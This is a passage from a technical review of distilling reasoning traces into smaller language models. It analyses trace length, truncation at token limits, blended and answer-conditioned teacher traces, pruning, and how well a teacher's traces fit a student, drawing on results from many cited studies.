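If checks repair 80% of errors, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and a 200-step solution succeeds 67% of the time instead of 13%. The 30-step solution with no checks still succeeds more often.

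More generally, a student whose traces have $k$ times as many steps must repair about $1 - 1/k$ of its errors to keep the same accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B's arithmetic answers became six times as long. If the number of steps grew in proportion, the student would have had to repair about five in six of its errors to remain as accurate as before.

The model overstates the danger of length because it treats every step as essential, although a student can abandon a wrong turn and still reach the right answer. It can also overstate the benefit of checking, because the repair formula assumes that each check has an independent chance of success. Checking did not help the student that kept calculating 11,250 + 50 as 11,290, because it repeated the same error.

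### Why there is a best length

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *When More is Less* that accuracy typically rises at first and then falls as a solution gains steps. Accumulated errors alone can't explain the initial rise, because they would make the shortest solution the most accurate. The pattern appeared in existing models and in controlled experiments, and the researchers proved that it arises in a simple theoretical model. The best number of steps was larger for harder tasks and smaller for more capable models.

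A simplified version of the argument, with an invented formula, shows where these results come from. Suppose a task contains an amount of work $T$, a model has ability $M$, and a solution divides the work equally among $N$ steps. Bigger steps are riskier, so let the risk in each step include a part that grows with the square of its size, $(T/MN)^2$. Every step also carries a small fixed risk $\sigma$, such as that of miscopying a number. Adding up the risks over $N$ steps gives

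$$P(\text{correct}) = \exp\!\left[-\frac{(T/M)^2}{N} - \sigma N\right].$$

The first term shrinks as the steps get smaller, and the second grows as they become more numerous. The two balance at

$$N^* = \frac{T}{M\sqrt{\sigma}}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.01$, the formula gives these chances of a correct answer:

| Steps | Easier task or abler model, $T/M = 1$ | Harder task or weaker model, $T/M = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
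| 3 | 70% | 5% |
| 10 | 82% | 37% |
| 30 | 72% | 55% |
| 100 | 36% | 34% |

The best number of steps is 10 for the easier task and 30 for the harder one. A more capable model can do more in each step, so it needs fewer steps.

This result seems to conflict with the finding that small students do better with short traces. If weaker models need smaller steps, they should benefit most from long solutions. The findings probably differ because "length" means different things in the two cases. In the formula, a longer solution divides the same work into smaller steps. A long trace from a reasoning model also revisits steps and abandons attempts, which adds risk without making the necessary steps easier. A small student may also have a higher fixed risk $\sigma$, which shortens its best length. If $\sigma$ is nine times as high, the best number of steps is a third as large.

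Luo and colleagues cite this work to support their explanation, but point out that earlier analyses of accumulated errors mostly used short chains of thought and small models, such as versions of GPT-2 with fewer than ten layers.

Current reasoning models tend to be less accurate when they write more. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) controls for question difficulty by comparing several attempts by the same model at the same question. On mathematics benchmarks, the attempt with the shortest reasoning was on average 2.2 to 15.7 points more accurate than a random attempt. Over all benchmarks, the longest was 5.4 to 18.8 points less accurate. The comparison excludes reasoning that hit the token limit, so truncation can't explain the gap.

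Length may still be a symptom of error rather than its cause, since a model that has gone wrong may keep searching for an answer that works. Wrong answers also came with longer traces in Boizard and colleagues' experiments. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) trained models to prefer shorter responses, and most of the reduction in length came from wrong answers, which were longer to begin with. Correct answers shrank by 10–25%.

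### Answers that never finish

A long answer can also fail without containing any mistake if it reaches the token limit before its conclusion. Luo and colleagues report the average length of answers but not how many were cut off, so their results mix failures caused by mistakes with failures caused by the limit. Kim, Jung and colleagues report the two separately in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*

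They used blended teachers like those of Lan and colleagues, with $\lambda$ again running from 0 (pure reasoning model) to 1 (pure instruct model). They blended three pairs of models, with 1.5, 4 and 8 billion parameters, at six values of $\lambda$ and used each blend to train three instruct students, for a total of 54 combinations. For each pair, all students trained on the same problems, those that the blended teacher had solved at all six values of $\lambda$.

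The students scored lower after training than before it in 41 of the 54 combinations. The table shows percent accuracy on 200 problems from MATH-500. Long traces come from the pure reasoning teacher, and short traces come from the pure instruct teacher.

| Teachers and student | Untrained | Long traces | Short traces | Outputs cut off, long → short | Change in accuracy on finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
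| 1.5B, Qwen 0.5B | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 70% → 4% | −4.4 |
| 1.5B, Llama 1B | 23.3 | 11.8 | 29.8 | 87% → 5% | −14.3 |
| 1.5B, OLMo 1B | 22.2 | 10.2 | 19.8 | 61% → 5% | +1.4 |
| 4B, Qwen 0.5B | 35.1 | 17.5 | 26.2 | 55% → 22% | −2.8 |
| 4B, Llama 1B | 23.3 | 17.1 | 23.6 | 52% → 14% | −6.2 |
| 4B, OLMo 1B | 22.2 | 10.5 | 16.2 | 51% → 16% | −0.2 |
| 8B, Qwen 0.5B | 35.1 | 16.2 | 24.9 | 59% → 13% | −5.8 |
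| 8B, Llama 1B | 23.3 | 15.0 | 30.3 | 73% → 6% | −10.2 |
| 8B, OLMo 1B | 22.2 | 11.7 | 13.4 | 58% → 14% | −4.6 |

Students trained on short traces were more accurate than those trained on long traces in all nine comparisons. But when Kim and colleagues counted only finished answers, the short-trace students did worse in eight of the nine. Most of their overall advantage came from having fewer answers cut off by the length limit.

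The long-trace students finished fewer answers, mostly on easier problems, which raises their accuracy on finished answers. The last column therefore does not show that they reasoned better.

The long training solutions averaged 2,100 to 3,100 tokens, but the students trained on them wrote 2,800 to 7,000 tokens on average, and between 14% and 80% of their answers ended in loops. One student, asked how many divisors 196 has, kept testing numbers until it hit the limit of 7,680 tokens. When the experimenters stopped the same answer after about 1,500 tokens and prompted the student for a conclusion, it gave the right one.

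Making the long-trace students answer after about 1,080 tokens on average worked less well across the whole test. It raised their mean accuracy only from 13.9% to 16.0%, far below the untrained students' 26.9%. By that point, the long-trace students either had not reached an answer or had already made errors in their reasoning.

Kim and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy with a different intervention. They had trained the students with LoRA, and they identified a set of directions in the added parameters that students of the "thinking" teachers shared. Removing those directions shortened the average answer from 4,820 to 1,075 tokens and raised mean accuracy to 24.7%. This links most of the harm to the long, reflective style the students had learned, although the edit also removed much of what else they had learned from the long traces. No such edit raised mean accuracy above that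 of the untrained students.

Truncation does not explain the whole loss, either. Six of the nine students trained on short traces also scored lower than before training, and they were 1.2 to 8.5 points less accurate even on answers that finished. In addition, OLMo can read only 4,096 tokens at a time, which cut off the ends of 6–29% of its long training solutions.

Kim and colleagues suspect that their students were in the dip that Luo and colleagues found, since none trained on more than about 2,300 solutions. They trained each student in batches of 32, with only about 100 to 200 updates. A student can evidently get worse without the very small batches or thousands of updates that Luo and colleagues used, although Kim and colleagues' students were small and their training method was different.

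### What blended teachers change

Lan and colleagues found that 3B students did best with a teacher somewhere between the two extremes. The table shows where, listing the 32B teacher's average length and accuracy on MATH-500 and each student's average over seven benchmarks.

| Weight on the instruct model, $\lambda$ | Teacher's tokens | Teacher's accuracy | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
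| 0 | 3,133 | 90.2 | 32.3 | 27.7 |
| 0.2 | 2,141 | 92.9 | 35.6 | 29.9 |
| 0.4 | 1,192 | 91.5 | 38.5 | 32.1 |
| 0.6 | 612 | 87.9 | 39.1 | 32.7 |
| 0.8 | 575 | 85.3 | 39.2 | 32.5 |
| 1 | 516 | 84.5 | 37.8 | 30.7 |

Lan and colleagues interpret the peak as a balance between informative traces and learnable ones. But the best teachers wrote only 575 and 612 tokens on average, much closer to the instruct model's 516 than to the reasoning model's 3,133. In the sample solutions, the teacher has dropped its reflective monologue by $\lambda = 0.6$ and writes an ordinary numbered solution. The students thus did best with solutions somewhat longer than the instruct model's, and the advantage over using the pure instruct teacher was only 1.5 to 2 points.

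The change from one style to the other can also be abrupt. With Kim and colleagues' 1.5B teachers, the share of solutions with a marked thinking section fell from 91% to zero between $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.4$. In all nine of their combinations of teachers and student, the student scored highest at $\lambda = 0.8$ or 1, where the teacher no longer wrote such a section. In five of the nine, the student stayed below its untrained score at every value of $\lambda$. Lan and colleagues don't report untrained scores, so we can't tell from their table whether the best blend improved the student or only harmed it least.

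Truncation probably affected the reasoning teacher as well. It was less accurate than the $\lambda = 0.2$ blend mainly on the hardest problems (75.4% versus 83.6%). Its outputs on those problems averaged 5,228 tokens, and the limit was 8,192.

Since no single blend was best on every benchmark, Lan and colleagues also chose a trace for each problem separately, looking for one that was informative to the student but not too improbable under the student model. This raised the Qwen student's average to 40.2% and the Llama student's to 32.9%, small gains over the best fixed blends.

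### Pruning traces

In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues shortened the teacher's traces instead of changing the teacher. They removed about 20% of the text in total, always from the middle, where they often saw repeated checks and backtracking. They compared this with keeping only the start or only the end of each trace. The table shows average accuracy on three benchmarks, with AIME 2024 alone in parentheses.

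| Student | Full trace | Start and end | Start only | End only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 73.5 (64.4) | 75.2 (68.9) | 73.7 (62.2) | 71.8 (60.0) |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 65.8 (50.0) | 67.5 (52.2) | 62.2 (40.0) | 59.9 (41.1) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 59.0 (36.7) | 60.0 (40.0) | 58.2 (38.9) | 52.7 (28.9) |

Cutting the middle of the traces raised every average by one or two points. On AIME, each gain was about one problem. Cutting the beginnings or ends caused losses larger than these gains. The 8B student lost about 9 points on AIME without the beginnings and 10 without the ends.

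In separate tests, models writing an answer paid little attention to the middle of a trace, and deleting the middle changed their answers less than deleting the start or end. However, this shows only that a model can reach the answer without the middle when it has the rest of a finished solution. A student model working alone must produce the solution itself, and may need the exploration in the middle to do so.

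Pruning traces by content has lowered accuracy on hard problems. DLCoT divides traces into four kinds of material and removes redundant paths. Ubukata (2026) reports in *D-CoT* that, in the DLCoT developers' own results, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 53.3% to 40.0%. That is a drop from 16 problems solved to 12, so chance could account for much of it. Ubukata thinks the pruning removed the variety of approaches that hard problems require.

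Another possible reason is that each problem needs a minimum amount of written work. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) reports a sharp threshold for each question: the model succeeds only if its chain of thought exceeds a certain number of tokens. Across prompts that asked for brevity in different ways, accuracy depended mainly on length. If harder questions have higher thresholds, a cut that is harmless on GSM8K could cause wrong answers on AIME.

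Ubukata's own method reorganises the reasoning. A teacher model generated about 5,000 pairs of good and flawed responses to practical problems, such as a supply-chain crisis. Tags in the good responses marked where to establish facts, calculate or look for alternatives. Qwen3-8B then learned to prefer the good response in each pair. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult four-option science questions, its accuracy rose from 43.0% to 52.9% while its answers shrank from 5,875 tokens to 2,153.

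Much of this gain came from the model finishing more of its answers. Before training, 30.9% of its outputs had no readable answer, compared with 3.5% afterwards. Giving every missing answer the 25% credit expected from a guess changes the scores to 50.8% and 54.5%, which shrinks the gain from 9.9 points to 3.7. Ubukata makes no such correction for the 9.1-point gain on MMLU-Pro, an exam-style test with up to ten options per question. The limit there was 2,048 tokens and the untrained model averaged 1,742, so it must often have hit the limit.

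Token filtering attempts a finer selection. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, applied it during reinforcement learning rather than distillation. They scored each token by comparing its log-probability $\ell_t$ with the average for the response, in units of the standard deviation:

$$\frac{\ell_t - \bar\ell}{\sigma_\ell}.$$

In one trace, an early "Wait" scored +0.47 and led the model to identify its misreading of the problem. A much later "Wait" scored −4.13 and started about 700 tokens of text questioning a step the model had already confirmed. The training penalised low-scoring passages once a response became too long. One version also rewarded high-scoring passages in correct answers.

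With that version, an 8B Qwen model used 63% fewer tokens, and its average on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 61.9% to 68.3%. The smallest model, at 0.6B parameters, fell from an average of 40.7% to 36.3%, and its correct answers on the 30 AIME 2025 problems fell from five to two. The other version slightly improved the smallest model's average but lowered a 1.5B model's average by 3.5 points.

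The token limit again makes the gains harder to interpret. Before this training, the 8B model averaged 7,737 tokens on AIME against a limit of 8,192, so many of its answers were probably cut off. Zeng and colleagues also report that their method can outperform Gemini 3.1 Pro at matched reasoning lengths. In that comparison, Gemini scored 10% on AIME with an average of 2,020 tokens. A one-trillion-parameter Kimi model solved none of the problems and averaged exactly 2,048 tokens, which suggests it hit a token limit every time.

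## Correct traces that make poor training data

Most distillation pipelines filter traces by checking only the final answer. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Gemma 2 27B. The model had to count the four-course programmes that contain English and at least one of two mathematics courses. It counted the same three programmes three times, missed the other six, and arrived at nine, which is correct. Chandra and colleagues checked ten such traces with correct answers by hand and judged four to be fundamentally flawed.

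Flawed reasoning can pass an answer check even more easily on multiple-choice questions. An audit of medical distillation, *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), points out that a trace can use faulty reasoning to rule out a diagnosis and still pass, either because that diagnosis was incorrect anyway or because a later step made up for the error.

Even a model trained only on valid traces can produce correct answers with invalid traces. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch on synthetic school mathematics, where a program can check every step. On problems with 15 operations, the longest in training, 0.5% of the model's correct answers had invalid traces. On problems with 23 operations, 31.6% did. A filter that checked only the final answers would have kept all of these traces.

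### Showing the teacher the answer

When a teacher model cannot solve a problem unaided, pipelines often fall back on answer-conditioned traces, which are written with access to the answer. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how training on these traces affects a student model.

Lee and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as both teacher and student. The model wrote solutions under two prompts, one with only the problem and one that also included the answer and an instruction to write a trace reaching it. They kept the 935 mathematics problems that the model got right under both prompts and took one correct trace per problem from each prompt. They then fine-tuned two copies of the model with identical settings, one on each set of traces. The table shows percent accuracy, averaged over three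 training runs.

| Test | Trained on traces written without the answer | Trained on answer-conditioned traces |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500 | 95.1 | 78.9 |
| MATH-500, easiest level only | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7 | 44.4 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 68.3 | 58.8 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 54.8 | 54.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple choice) | 37.6 | 40.2 |

The programming result comes from a separate pair of students, trained on 379 programming problems whose solutions had all passed their tests.

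The untrained model already scored 95.2% on MATH-500, so training on its own ordinary traces changed almost nothing, but training on the answer-conditioned traces hurt performance considerably. The loss was largest on the hardest problems. AIME had only 60 questions, but the gap there was at least 26 points in every run.

On the two multiple-choice tests, both differences could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the format, since a student can pick an option without deriving it. However, the untrained model scored only 54.9% on MMLU, which is low for a model that solves 95% of MATH-500, so the test setup may have hidden a difference.

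### Justification in place of search

At test time, a student given a question $x$ has to sample its reasoning $r$ from $P(r \mid x)$, because it doesn't have the answer $y$. Traces written without the answer come from that distribution. Lee and colleagues describe answer-conditioned traces as samples from $P(r \mid x, y)$, where the model no longer needs to search. It can choose the approach that works and present it as if the choice were obvious, so a student that imitates these traces never sees how to find an approach.

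The notation hides a subtlety. Ordinary traces that survive the answer filter are also conditioned on the answer in the strict sense, since they follow

$$P(r \mid x, \text{trace ends in } y) = \frac{P(r, y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x)}.$$

Conditioning on a correct result is therefore harmless here. Displaying the answer in the prompt is different, because the model then produces whatever text is likely to follow that prompt, which depends on the prompt's instructions.

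Lee and colleagues tested this by keeping the answer visible and changing only the instruction. When they told the model to derive the solution from scratch and reveal the answer at the end, the student scored 90.7% on MATH-500, recovering nearly three-quarters of the loss. Two more neutral prompts, "final-check" and "out-of-band", gave 93.7% and 94.3%. Most of the harm therefore came from asking the model to reason towards the answer, and showing it the answer accounted for only about one percentage point.

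The clearest sign of a problem in answer-conditioned traces is that the answer often appears too early. It appeared in the first fifth of the reasoning in 47.4% of them, compared with 26.6% of ordinary traces. The student trained on answer-conditioned traces learned to do the same, giving its final answer that early in 48.7% of its test outputs, compared with 36.5% for the student trained on ordinary traces.

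Length does not explain the loss. The answer-conditioned traces were usually shorter, so Lee and colleagues cut each ordinary trace to the length of its counterpart, kept the correct answer, and trained another student, which scored 95.0%. At test time, the student trained on answer-conditioned traces wrote longer outputs than the other student, and 7.4% of its outputs contained no readable answer, compared with 0.4% of the other student's. Where both students finished, the one trained on answer-conditioned traces was still 9.5 points less accurate.

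To find which traces lowered accuracy, Lee and colleagues split the 935 answer-conditioned traces by whether the answer appeared in the first fifth of the trace. A student trained on the 438 early-answer traces scored 64.2%, and one trained on the other 497 scored 86.2%. Differences between the problems in the two groups might have caused this gap, so Lee and colleagues also trained students on the ordinary traces for each set of problems. Those students scored 94.0% and 94.8%. Subtracting the difference between these controls leaves an effect of 21.2 points in this run and an average of 16.9 points over three runs.

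They then deleted from each early-answer trace the one line that first stated the answer, about 1.4% of the text, and the student's score rose from 64.2% to 88.8%. The remaining 98.6% of the trace taught the student reasonably well, which suggests that the trace as a whole is not a worthless justification. A better explanation is that the deleted line trains the student to state an answer before working it out, much as an answer-first training target does, and everything after it then depends on a guess. An early answer is not necessarily harmful. Nearly half of the ordinary traces for the same 438 problems also stated the answer early, presumably because the model had solved the problem quickly, and they did no damage.

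### Rationalisation in STaR

The practice goes back at least to Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR* ("Self-Taught Reasoner"). They prompted GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to write rationales for a set of questions, fine-tuned it on the rationales that reached the correct answer, and repeated the cycle with the improved model. The cycle eventually stalls because the model learns nothing from questions it never gets right. They gave the model the answers to those questions as hints and asked for rationales, which they called rationalisation. They removed the hints before training, so the data looked as if the model had reasoned without them.

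On CommonSenseQA, accuracy was 60.0% with answer-only fine-tuning, 68.8% with the cycle without rationalisation, and 72.5% when rationalisation was added. On GSM8K, rationalisation raised accuracy only from 10.1% to 10.7%, but it had supplied just 0.5% of the training questions. It also sped up learning on long addition, where the required layout makes the model write out every column and leaves little room for reasoning backward from the answer.

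Zelikman and colleagues had already found that a correct answer was only weak evidence of sound reasoning. Sampling more randomly produced more correct answers, but more of them followed bad reasoning, and models trained on these samples performed worse.

Lee and colleagues' main experiment covers only problems the model could solve unaided, whereas STaR reveals the answer only after the model fails a problem. To imitate STaR, they also added answer-conditioned traces for the failed problems to a set of ordinary correct traces. This lowered Qwen3-8B's MATH-500 score from 95.2% to 91.2%, with answer-conditioned traces making up 45.8% of the data. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score fell from 92.2% to 90.7%, with a share of 27.6%.

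So the extra problems did not make up for the way the model had written their solutions. The 2022 gains could still be real, because GPT-J scored 36.6% on CommonSenseQA when prompted to reason, so it had little skill to lose, and the test is multiple choice.

### Screening a teacher before training

The early-answer symptom also gives a cheap test. Lee and colleagues call the share of traces that state the answer in the first fifth the answer-first rate (AFR), and measure how much it rises when the teacher sees the answer:

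$$\Delta\text{AFR} = \text{AFR}_{\text{answer shown}} - \text{AFR}_{\text{answer hidden}}$$

They computed this for eight reasoning models, each of which then trained on its own traces. The last three columns show MATH-500 accuracy.

| Model | $\Delta$AFR, points | Untrained | Answer hidden | Answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.6 | 96.0 | 94.0 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +26.2 | 92.6 | 89.6 | 59.8 |
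| Qwen3-8B | +20.8 | 95.2 | 95.1 | 78.9 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | +17.9 | 95.4 | 92.2 | 74.6 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | +11.1 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 82.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +11.0 | 79.6 | 89.7 | 82.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | +9.3 | 88.2 | 92.2 | 83.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −0.2 | 77.8 | 65.8 | 64.6 |

The correlation between $\Delta$AFR and the accuracy lost by showing the answer is 0.96 across eight models. Lee and colleagues predicted four of the losses before testing the students. They predicted a loss of 17.4 points for Llama-Nemotron and measured 17.6, and their largest error was 5.4 points, for Qwen3-1.7B. Eight models is a small sample, though, and they excluded a ninth, Phi-4-reasoning, because both of its students collapsed to under 5% accuracy. That model had the largest $\Delta$AFR.

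The measure predicts only the extra harm from showing the answer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B has the safest value in the table, yet it lost 12 points when trained on its own ordinary traces. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B improved even when trained on answer-conditioned traces, but by seven points less than with ordinary traces. A comparison with the untrained model alone would miss that difference.

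Answer-conditioned traces also harmed other student models. Qwen3-8B lost 14.8 points when trained on traces from Llama-Nemotron and 10.2 when trained on traces from GLM. Qwen3-1.7B lost an average of 6.9 points when trained on traces from Qwen3-8B, but the three runs ranged from a loss of 16.8 to a gain of 0.2.

### Answers that are easy to check and hard to derive

A trace can be correct in every line and come from a perfect procedure, yet omit what a student model needs to repeat that procedure. Patel (2026), in *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, studied nine puzzle tasks from a public competition. For each task, Patel wrote a program that solved the puzzles and wrote out its steps, then used this text to train a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model with LoRA. The test puzzles came from the same generators as the training puzzles, and the model could write at most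 7,680 tokens.

| Task | Program's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Roman numerals, unit conversion, falling objects | 100% | about 100% |
| Letter-substitution cipher | 100% | about 99% |
| Finding a rule that transforms eight bits | 98.9% | 67.8% |
| Cryptarithm, operator seen in the examples | 71% | 1–7% |

In a cryptarithm, symbols replace the digits and operators in a few example equations. The solver has to work out which digit or operation each symbol stands for and whether the numbers are written backwards. A proposed key is easy to check by substituting it into the equations. But because the generator assigns symbols at random, the solver can't infer a symbol's meaning from the symbol itself. To find the key, it has to guess, follow the consequences, and back up when they contradict an equation.

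In long division, by contrast, each line follows from the lines above it. Patel tested how often cryptarithms can be solved this way by running a version of the program that made only forced deductions and never guessed. It solved 1 of 659 puzzles. A written solution must therefore either include the search, which may not fit in the token limit, or state a correct guess without any reason for it. The second kind of trace has the same defect as an answer-conditioned one, because the writer already knew the answer.

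Patel tried eleven designs for the traces, along with reinforcement learning and training on the model's own successes. None got above 7%. An audit of the student's outputs found that in the most common kind of elimination step, the arithmetic was always right, but the conclusion followed from it in only 34.9% of cases. In one output, the student was looking for a product ending in 4, correctly wrote that 6 × 4 ends in 4, and then said that nothing matched. That phrase had always been true where it appeared in the training data, so the student could learn to write it without learning to check whether anything matched.

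Patel then retrained the model with the key revealed in the prompt, which turns the search into a lookup. Accuracy rose from 3% to 57.1%. Revealing half the key gave 4.8%, or two of the 42 test puzzles. Patel reads these results as proof that the lack of a forward derivation causes the failure. They are good evidence, but revealing the key also shortens the work and removes the ambiguity that affects about a quarter of the puzzles, so the test does not isolate one cause.

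### Search that students do learn

Patel's title is too strong as a general claim. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained 250-million-parameter models from scratch on Countdown, a game in which players combine four numbers to reach a target. They trained one model on only the best solution to each problem and another on the full record of a program's search, including dead ends. Only about 57% of those search records reached the target. The search-trained model still solved 51.27% of new problems, compared with 25.73% for the other model.

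Countdown differs from Patel's cryptarithms in ways that probably matter. A Countdown problem with four numbers has 1,152 possible paths, while the cryptarithms allow up to about 50 billion combinations of digits and operations. The Countdown trace also records the current state at each step, so the student can always read it there.

Learning to search, however, is not always the best use of compute. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) compared students trained on search traces with students trained only on correct solutions, which were allowed several attempts at each problem within the same total compute. A problem counted as solved if any answer was right, which suits games where answers are easy to check. The search-trained student did worse on Countdown and better on hard Sudoku. On Countdown it had copied the inefficient search order of the program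 that wrote its traces, while the other student found shorter routes. Leaving one step of the search unwritten brought the search-trained student roughly level, which suggests that spelling out every step had also held it back.

Patel's result is therefore best read as a limit on searches too large to write out. Three other fine-tuned models, with 3 to 21 billion parameters, also scored 4% or less on the cryptarithms, so the failure is not unique to Nemotron. Patel also prompted two larger models without fine-tuning them. They scored 5% and 0% on 20 puzzles each, but the one that scored 0% ran out of tokens every time. Patel did not test any model with room to write out a long search.

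The competition's winners avoided the limit by computing the hard part in advance. They had their model memorise a catalogue of 4,205 equation patterns with the candidate keys for each, so that in its trace the model only had to recall those keys and check them against the other equations.

### Wrong answers and wrong steps

Incorrect traces might still help a student. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, damaging the traces in different ways. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

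| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 56.7 |
| Correct | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| Steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5 |

Training on traces with wrong answers lowered the score by only 3.2 points, and three AIME problems account for 2.5 of those. Shuffling the steps eliminated the entire gain, although every step was still present and correct. Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that structure matters and content hardly does, but performance collapsed with fully random digits, so their conclusion holds only while enough of the content survives. In both the shuffled traces and the early-answer traces, a step no longer follows from what precedes it.

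Traces with wrong answers probably remain useful because the error is often a single mistake in otherwise valid work. Chandra and colleagues also found such traces useful for training smaller students. On MBPP, a set of Python problems, Gemma 2 2B scored 22% after training on human solutions, 26% after training on model-written solutions that failed their tests, and 29% after training on ones that passed. Correctness mattered far more on Countdown, where a single mistake ruins the result. The same student scored 16% there after training on wrong traces and 36% after training on correct ones.

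They also mixed in traces that a model had deliberately filled with errors, including invented formulas and false lemmas. Gemma's accuracy on MATH-500 was 23% without these traces, 18% when they made up a quarter of the training data, and 8% when they made up all of it. It was 12% before training. The scores after training are the best from each run, which makes every run look better.

Other studies differ on whether filtering out traces with wrong answers helps. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), training on all 1,000 collected traces gave 50.0% on AIME 2025 and 53.3% on HMMT, another competition, while training on only the 421 with correct answers gave 43.3% and 33.3%. But the full set was more than twice as large and kept more of the long attempts at hard problems, so the gain may have nothing to do with the wrong answers. In *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025), by contrast, Llama 3.1 8B did best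 on SQuAD-v2, a reading test, when trained only on correct traces, worse when trained on all of them, and worst when trained only on incorrect ones.

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) trained small student models on correct answers paired with deliberately incorrect traces, and the students still answered questions well. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) reports that these students did better than students trained on correct traces. On such questions, a student may be able to learn the answer directly, without relying on the content of the trace.

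Puduppully and colleagues could test that possibility because they included a model trained without traces. They shuffled the tokens in the opening sentences of each trace, or paired each problem with a trace from a different problem.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
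| First 30% scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| All scrambled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| From another problem | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

Always answering zero would score about 15%. Scrambling the opening did no harm at first, probably because a solution has to begin by copying a number from the problem. With 30% scrambled, the model still did much better than one trained without traces, although none of its own traces was valid. The model with borrowed traces answered most short problems correctly while writing solutions to something else. On problems of up to 15 operations, however, it scored about six points below the model trained without traces, so the irrelevant text had made it worse.

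## Traces that do not match how the student writes

A correct and complete trace can still be a poor fit for a student because another model wrote it. Yang and colleagues suspected that GPT-OSS-120B's traces had this problem, since the students may have assigned low probability to their wording, notation and stylistic patterns.

### How the mismatch does harm

A token's loss is its negative log-probability, so fine-tuning pushes hardest on the tokens to which the student assigns low probability. Some of these tokens express an idea that the student lacks, while others only reflect the teacher's phrasing, such as opening with "We need to" where the student would write "Okay, let's see". Fine-tuning changes the student's parameters to fit both kinds.

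Exposure bias makes this mismatch worse, because at test time the student must continue from its own text, including its mistakes. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) describes how small departures from the teacher's style accumulate over a long chain until the student is continuing from text unlike anything in its training data.

### Measuring the fit

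The usual measure of fit is the student's average log-probability of a trace $r$ with $n$ tokens, given the question $x$:

$$\ell(r) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(r_t \mid x, r_{<t})$$

The average surprisal is $-\ell(r)$, and $e^{\ell(r)}$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) uses this mean to compare how likely a sentence is under the teacher and the student.

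Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student gives the tokens of a four-token trace probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8. The average log-probability is −0.16 and the geometric mean is 0.85. If the last token has a probability of 0.005 instead, the average falls to −1.43, the geometric mean falls to 0.24, and that token accounts for 92% of the loss.

It would be a mistake to pick the most probable traces for this reason. If the student already gives every token a probability near 1, the loss is near zero and there is almost nothing to learn. Training on the student's own unfiltered samples gives no signal at all on average, because the expected gradient is

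$$\mathbb{E}_{r \sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(r \mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta \sum_r p_\theta(r \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Keeping only correct samples adds some signal, but Qwen3-8B's score hardly moved when Lee and colleagues trained it on its own correct traces.

Yang and colleagues' results from 11 teachers are consistent with this. With Qwen2.5-7B as the student, Magistral-Small's traces had an average surprisal of 0.55 and led to a score of 47.6%. Qwen3-8B's traces had a slightly higher surprisal, 0.65, and led to a score of 52.0%. GPT-OSS-20B's traces had a surprisal of 1.36 and led to a score of 42.7%.

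Yang and colleagues therefore looked for traces whose tokens have a low probability but still rank high among the student's options. A token with a probability of 5% can be the student's second choice or its fifteenth. Their rank-surprisal ratio divides the total rank by the total surprisal, and lower values are better:

$$\text{RSR}(r) = \frac{\sum_t \min(\text{rank}_t, 100)}{\sum_t -\log p_\theta(r_t \mid x, r_{<t})}$$

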